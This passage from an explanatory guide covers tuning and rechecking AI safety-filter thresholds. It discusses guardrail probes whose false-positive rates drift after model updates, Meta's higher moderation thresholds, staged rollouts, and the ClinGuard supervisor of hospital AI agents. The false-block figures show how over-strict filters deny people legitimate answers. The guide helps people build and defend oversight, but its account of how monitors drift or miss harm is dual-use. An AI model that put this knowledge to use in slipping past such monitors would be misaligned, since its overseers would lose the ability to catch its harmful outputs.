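If a vendor's threshold did equally badly on the health service's messages, the promised 10,000 false blocks per million would become 20,000 to 36,000. A clinic's messages probably differ from general chat more than the two collections differ from each other. Even within one organisation, phone app users may ask different questions from website users, so the sample should come from the channel where the filter will run.

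### After an update

The classifier's scores can also change while its threshold stays the same. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied this in probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity instead of the text. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the language model with an updated version without changing the probe or its threshold.

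| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 9 | 9 |
| False positive rate at least doubled | 8 | 2 |
| False positive rate fell by at least half | 0 | 1 |
| Smaller change | 1 | 6 |

Most updates in the first phase turned a raw language model into a chat assistant, while most in the second changed a model that was already an assistant. The second kind is closer to the updates a deployer usually faces. However, the two phases also formatted prompts differently, so the counts don't show that one kind of update is safer.

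The largest rise, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came when a probe on the model Mistral 7B moved from the raw version to the chat version. The chance that the probe scored a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one barely changed, falling from 91.7% to 91.1%. The update had shifted and spread the scores but mostly kept their order, so a test of ranking quality alone would not have detected the problem.

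A test that used only harmful prompts would have been worse, because recall rose from 39.6% to 79.1% and the update would have looked like an improvement. In effect, the update had made the filter much stricter. A later update, from one chat version of Mistral to the next, cut recall from 73.8% to 36.5%, again with little change in ranking.

To repair the threshold, Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the updated model and used the scores to set a new threshold for a 1% false positive rate. This required no new labels and brought the average false positive rate back to between 0.98% and 1.02% in all nine comparisons of the first phase. Recall did not always recover; in the worst case, it was 35.1%, compared with 39.6% before the update.

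The models in the study had at most 9 billion parameters. A filter that reads only the user's text would not change when the assistant's model does, but it would change when the vendor updates it. An output classifier also receives different text when a new model writes the replies. Deployers should therefore recheck the threshold whenever the filter or the assistant's model changes.

Stored prompts make this quick, but a health service may have deleted the text of its labelled messages to protect privacy. Staff can then write realistic replacements, or score a fresh random sample and read only the highest-scoring messages. Fresh prompts worked about as well as stored ones in the study.

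A deployer also has to detect updates to the classifier. One cheap method is to send it the same 50 invented messages every night. If their scores change by more than the usual small variation, somebody has probably changed the classifier.

### Meta's higher thresholds

In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company would raise the thresholds on its social media filters, requiring "much higher confidence" before they removed a post. He called this a tradeoff and accepted that Meta would "catch less bad stuff". The company also stopped using the filters to look for less serious violations and began relying on users to report them.

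Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, and reports that mistakes in the United States had since halved. By the next quarter they had fallen by more than 75%, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

These falls are in the number of mistakes, which would drop even at the same accuracy if Meta removed less. Automated removals did fall, from 35 million in the six months before the change to 17.2 million in the six months after, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. Precision is a better measure of accuracy, and it has risen more modestly from the 80% to 90% implied by the December 2024 estimate. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts it at about 91% for Facebook and 92%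 for Instagram at the end of June 2026.

Meta also estimates prevalence, the share of content views that include a violation. It reported little change for most types of harm, with the main exception being violent and graphic content on Facebook.

| Period | Violent and graphic content | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing, and the work to reduce mistakes |
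| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for reviewers |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the world |

The reported figure roughly tripled in 18 months, but it is hard to say how much of the increase came from the higher thresholds. Meta attributed an increase in the second quarter of 2025 to its efforts to reduce mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes that quarter's rise mostly to changes in how reviewers label the samples, which would raise measured prevalence even if the posts had stayed the same. The measure may have changed again since then, because Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that later figures would use AI tools.

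An outside study reached a much more negative conclusion. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, analysed nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress in the six months before and after the change, as The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) reports. Threats of violence rose from 1,800 to 7,600. But Ynetnews also reports that the sample grew from 2.2 million to 5.6 million comments, partly because Meta had begun to recommend more political content.

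Threats therefore rose from about 0.08% of comments to 0.14%, a factor of 1.7 instead of four. Harassment more than doubled, from 15,700 comments to 39,900, but stayed at 0.7% of the total. The researchers' classifier was about 79% accurate, which adds uncertainty. Meta questioned the conclusions and said its own data showed stable levels of hate speech throughout 2025.

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effects of changes made at the same time. Within a few months, Meta raised its thresholds, narrowed what its filters looked for, added layers of review and promoted political posts. The results are therefore only weak evidence that a somewhat higher threshold prevents many mistakes while missing modestly more harm. They also may not apply to a private question about a medicine, which differs greatly from a post that millions may see.

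### Rolling out a change

A service can learn more by running two settings at the same time on randomly chosen users. Suppose the health service wants to move from the strict setting to the moderate one. It first runs the new threshold in shadow, while the old one still decides which messages are blocked. Experts then read a sample of the messages that score between the two thresholds. A pharmacist judges questions about doses, and a benefits adviser or fraud specialist judges questions about payments. If the harmful messages share a pattern, a separate rule might catch them without a lower threshold for everyone.

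The service then gives the new setting to 5% of users, later to 25%, and then to everyone. It should assign each user to one setting so that the filter doesn't change between their messages. The 5% would send about 50,000 of a million messages. Their false blocks would fall from about 1,000 to 100, which is easy to see in the logs. Misses would rise from about one to five, and the service would probably not find any of them.

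A staged release can therefore confirm the drop in false blocks and reveal technical faults, but evidence on misses must come from the labelled sample. The service can reduce the risk by continuing to show crisis information to people whose messages score between the thresholds.

Before the release, the service should write down what would make it switch back. A good trigger is an incident that the estimates did not predict, such as several similar requests for a lethal dose in one week. A single missed harmful message is a poor trigger, because the moderate setting is expected to add 75 misses per million messages, and the service would reverse the change over a miss it had already expected. It should also set a limit on false blocks, because limits on misses alone would push the setting towards strictness after every incident.

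Daily flag counts give the fastest warning of a fault. At the moderate setting, a service with 10,000 messages a day would expect about 24 flags a day. If flags are independent, chance alone would produce 40 or more on fewer than about one day a year. A count that high could follow a software update or a disturbing news story, so someone should read the flagged messages before changing anything. A sudden drop below ten also needs checking.

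Each setting should have a review date, perhaps three months away. The review should come sooner if the vendor updates the classifier, the assistant gains a new tool or language, or the service changes its labelling policy.

*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) describes a written procedure of this kind. The ClinGuard system supervises AI agents that coordinate hospital work, such as finding a nursing-home place for a patient. It checks each action an agent proposes and can approve it, veto it, return it for revision or pass it to a person.

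ClinGuard stores every threshold with a version number, and each decision record shows which version applied. Thresholds start at cautious defaults, such as a confidence of 0.9, and staff tune them in shadow mode for each task and risk level. If people override the system's decisions more often than a preset limit, staff adjust the threshold in shadow mode and return it to use only after clinicians have reviewed the results. An automatic "circuit breaker" can also reduce what the system may do on its own. Some rules cannot be adjusted. For example, the system must record every verdict and cannot approve an action while uncertainty remains unresolved.

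Wu and colleagues have tested parts of the design on past hospital records but not in live care. They claim no benefit to safety or workload, and their pilot at Duke University is still a proposal. The override ceiling would also need adapting for an assistant's filter, because a patient whose question is blocked usually can't see and overrule the decision as a clinician can with ClinGuard. The closest substitute is the share of sampled blocks that reviewers judge to be wrong.

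### The first day

A new assistant has no message history, but its operator often has similar text from other channels, such as a benefits office's emails, call notes and website searches, or a bank's web chats. These show how customers describe their problems, although people may write differently to an assistant. Staff who answer the phones can also write several hundred realistic questions, including awkward ones about overdoses, debt and stolen cards.

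If a setting flags none of 299 such messages, its false positive rate on messages from the same source is below 1%, with 95% confidence. This is weaker evidence than a sample of live traffic, but it is enough to reject a setting that blocks 20 of the 299 messages. The office should also test the classifier on a smaller set of harmful messages, written with experts, to check that it recognises each kind of harm it is meant to stop.

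Microsoft advises starting with a restrictive threshold and relaxing it later, but for most categories a better start is a moderate threshold for blocking and a lower one for crisis information or human review. Starting strict has some merit, because the harm from a miss can be irreversible and the operator knows least on the first day. But running a strict threshold in shadow mode collects the same information without blocking anyone, and a temporary setting can easily become permanent when few people complain. An operator that does start with the strictest setting should set a date in advance to review the flags and reconsider the threshold.

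It also helps to launch the assistant to only a few hundred people at first, during office hours, so that staff can read every flag and step in when one is wrong. At a 2% false positive rate, the first 1,000 messages would produce about 20 false flags, which would take about 40 minutes to read. Those 1,000 messages would also provide the first sample for setting a threshold by rank.

### Who can change the setting

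A deployer can set a threshold by rank if it runs the classifier itself or its vendor returns scores. If the vendor offers only a menu of preset levels, the deployer can only choose among those.

Only the vendor sets some thresholds, such as OpenAI's for GPT-5 and Anthropic's for Fable 5. If a deployer finds that one of these causes many false blocks, it can report examples, send the affected questions to another model or change vendors. Adjusting its own filter would not change the vendor's blocks.

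A deployer can deal with part of this by contract, asking for notice before the classifier changes, continued access to the old version for a period afterward, and error rates for the new one. It should also name the person in its own organization who may change the settings. If that person is accountable only for misses, the settings are likely to become stricter, so someone responsible for customers' access should share the decision.

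### Monitoring duties in December 2026

The EU's AI Act will require formal monitoring of high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 for those in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the Annex III start date from 2 August 2026, National Law Review reports.

Providers of high-risk systems will then need a post-sale monitoring system and a plan for it. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, the European Commission no longer has to issue a binding template for the plan. It must instead publish guidance that includes a template by 2 September 2027, three months before the Annex III rules begin. Under the Act as adopted, deployers must monitor a system in line with the provider's instructions, report risks to the provider and keep automatic logs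 for at least six months.

These rules probably don't cover most assistants' filters, but they probably would cover a self-harm score used for crisis triage. The provider of a covered filter should document the range of permitted thresholds in advance, because the Act treats changes that the provider planned for in its original assessment more lightly than unforeseen ones.

Some duties already apply under other laws. EU data protection law requires an organisation that has assessed the privacy risks of its data processing to review the assessment when those risks change, for example when it starts storing messages for labelling. The EU's medical device rules require monitoring of an assistant that counts as a medical device, regardless of the AI Act's timetable. In Great Britain, the public sector equality duty continues after launch, so a benefits office that checked its filter for bias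 once should check again after an update. In the United States, the duty under Section 1557 to look for discrimination risks is also ongoing, if it covers the filter at all.
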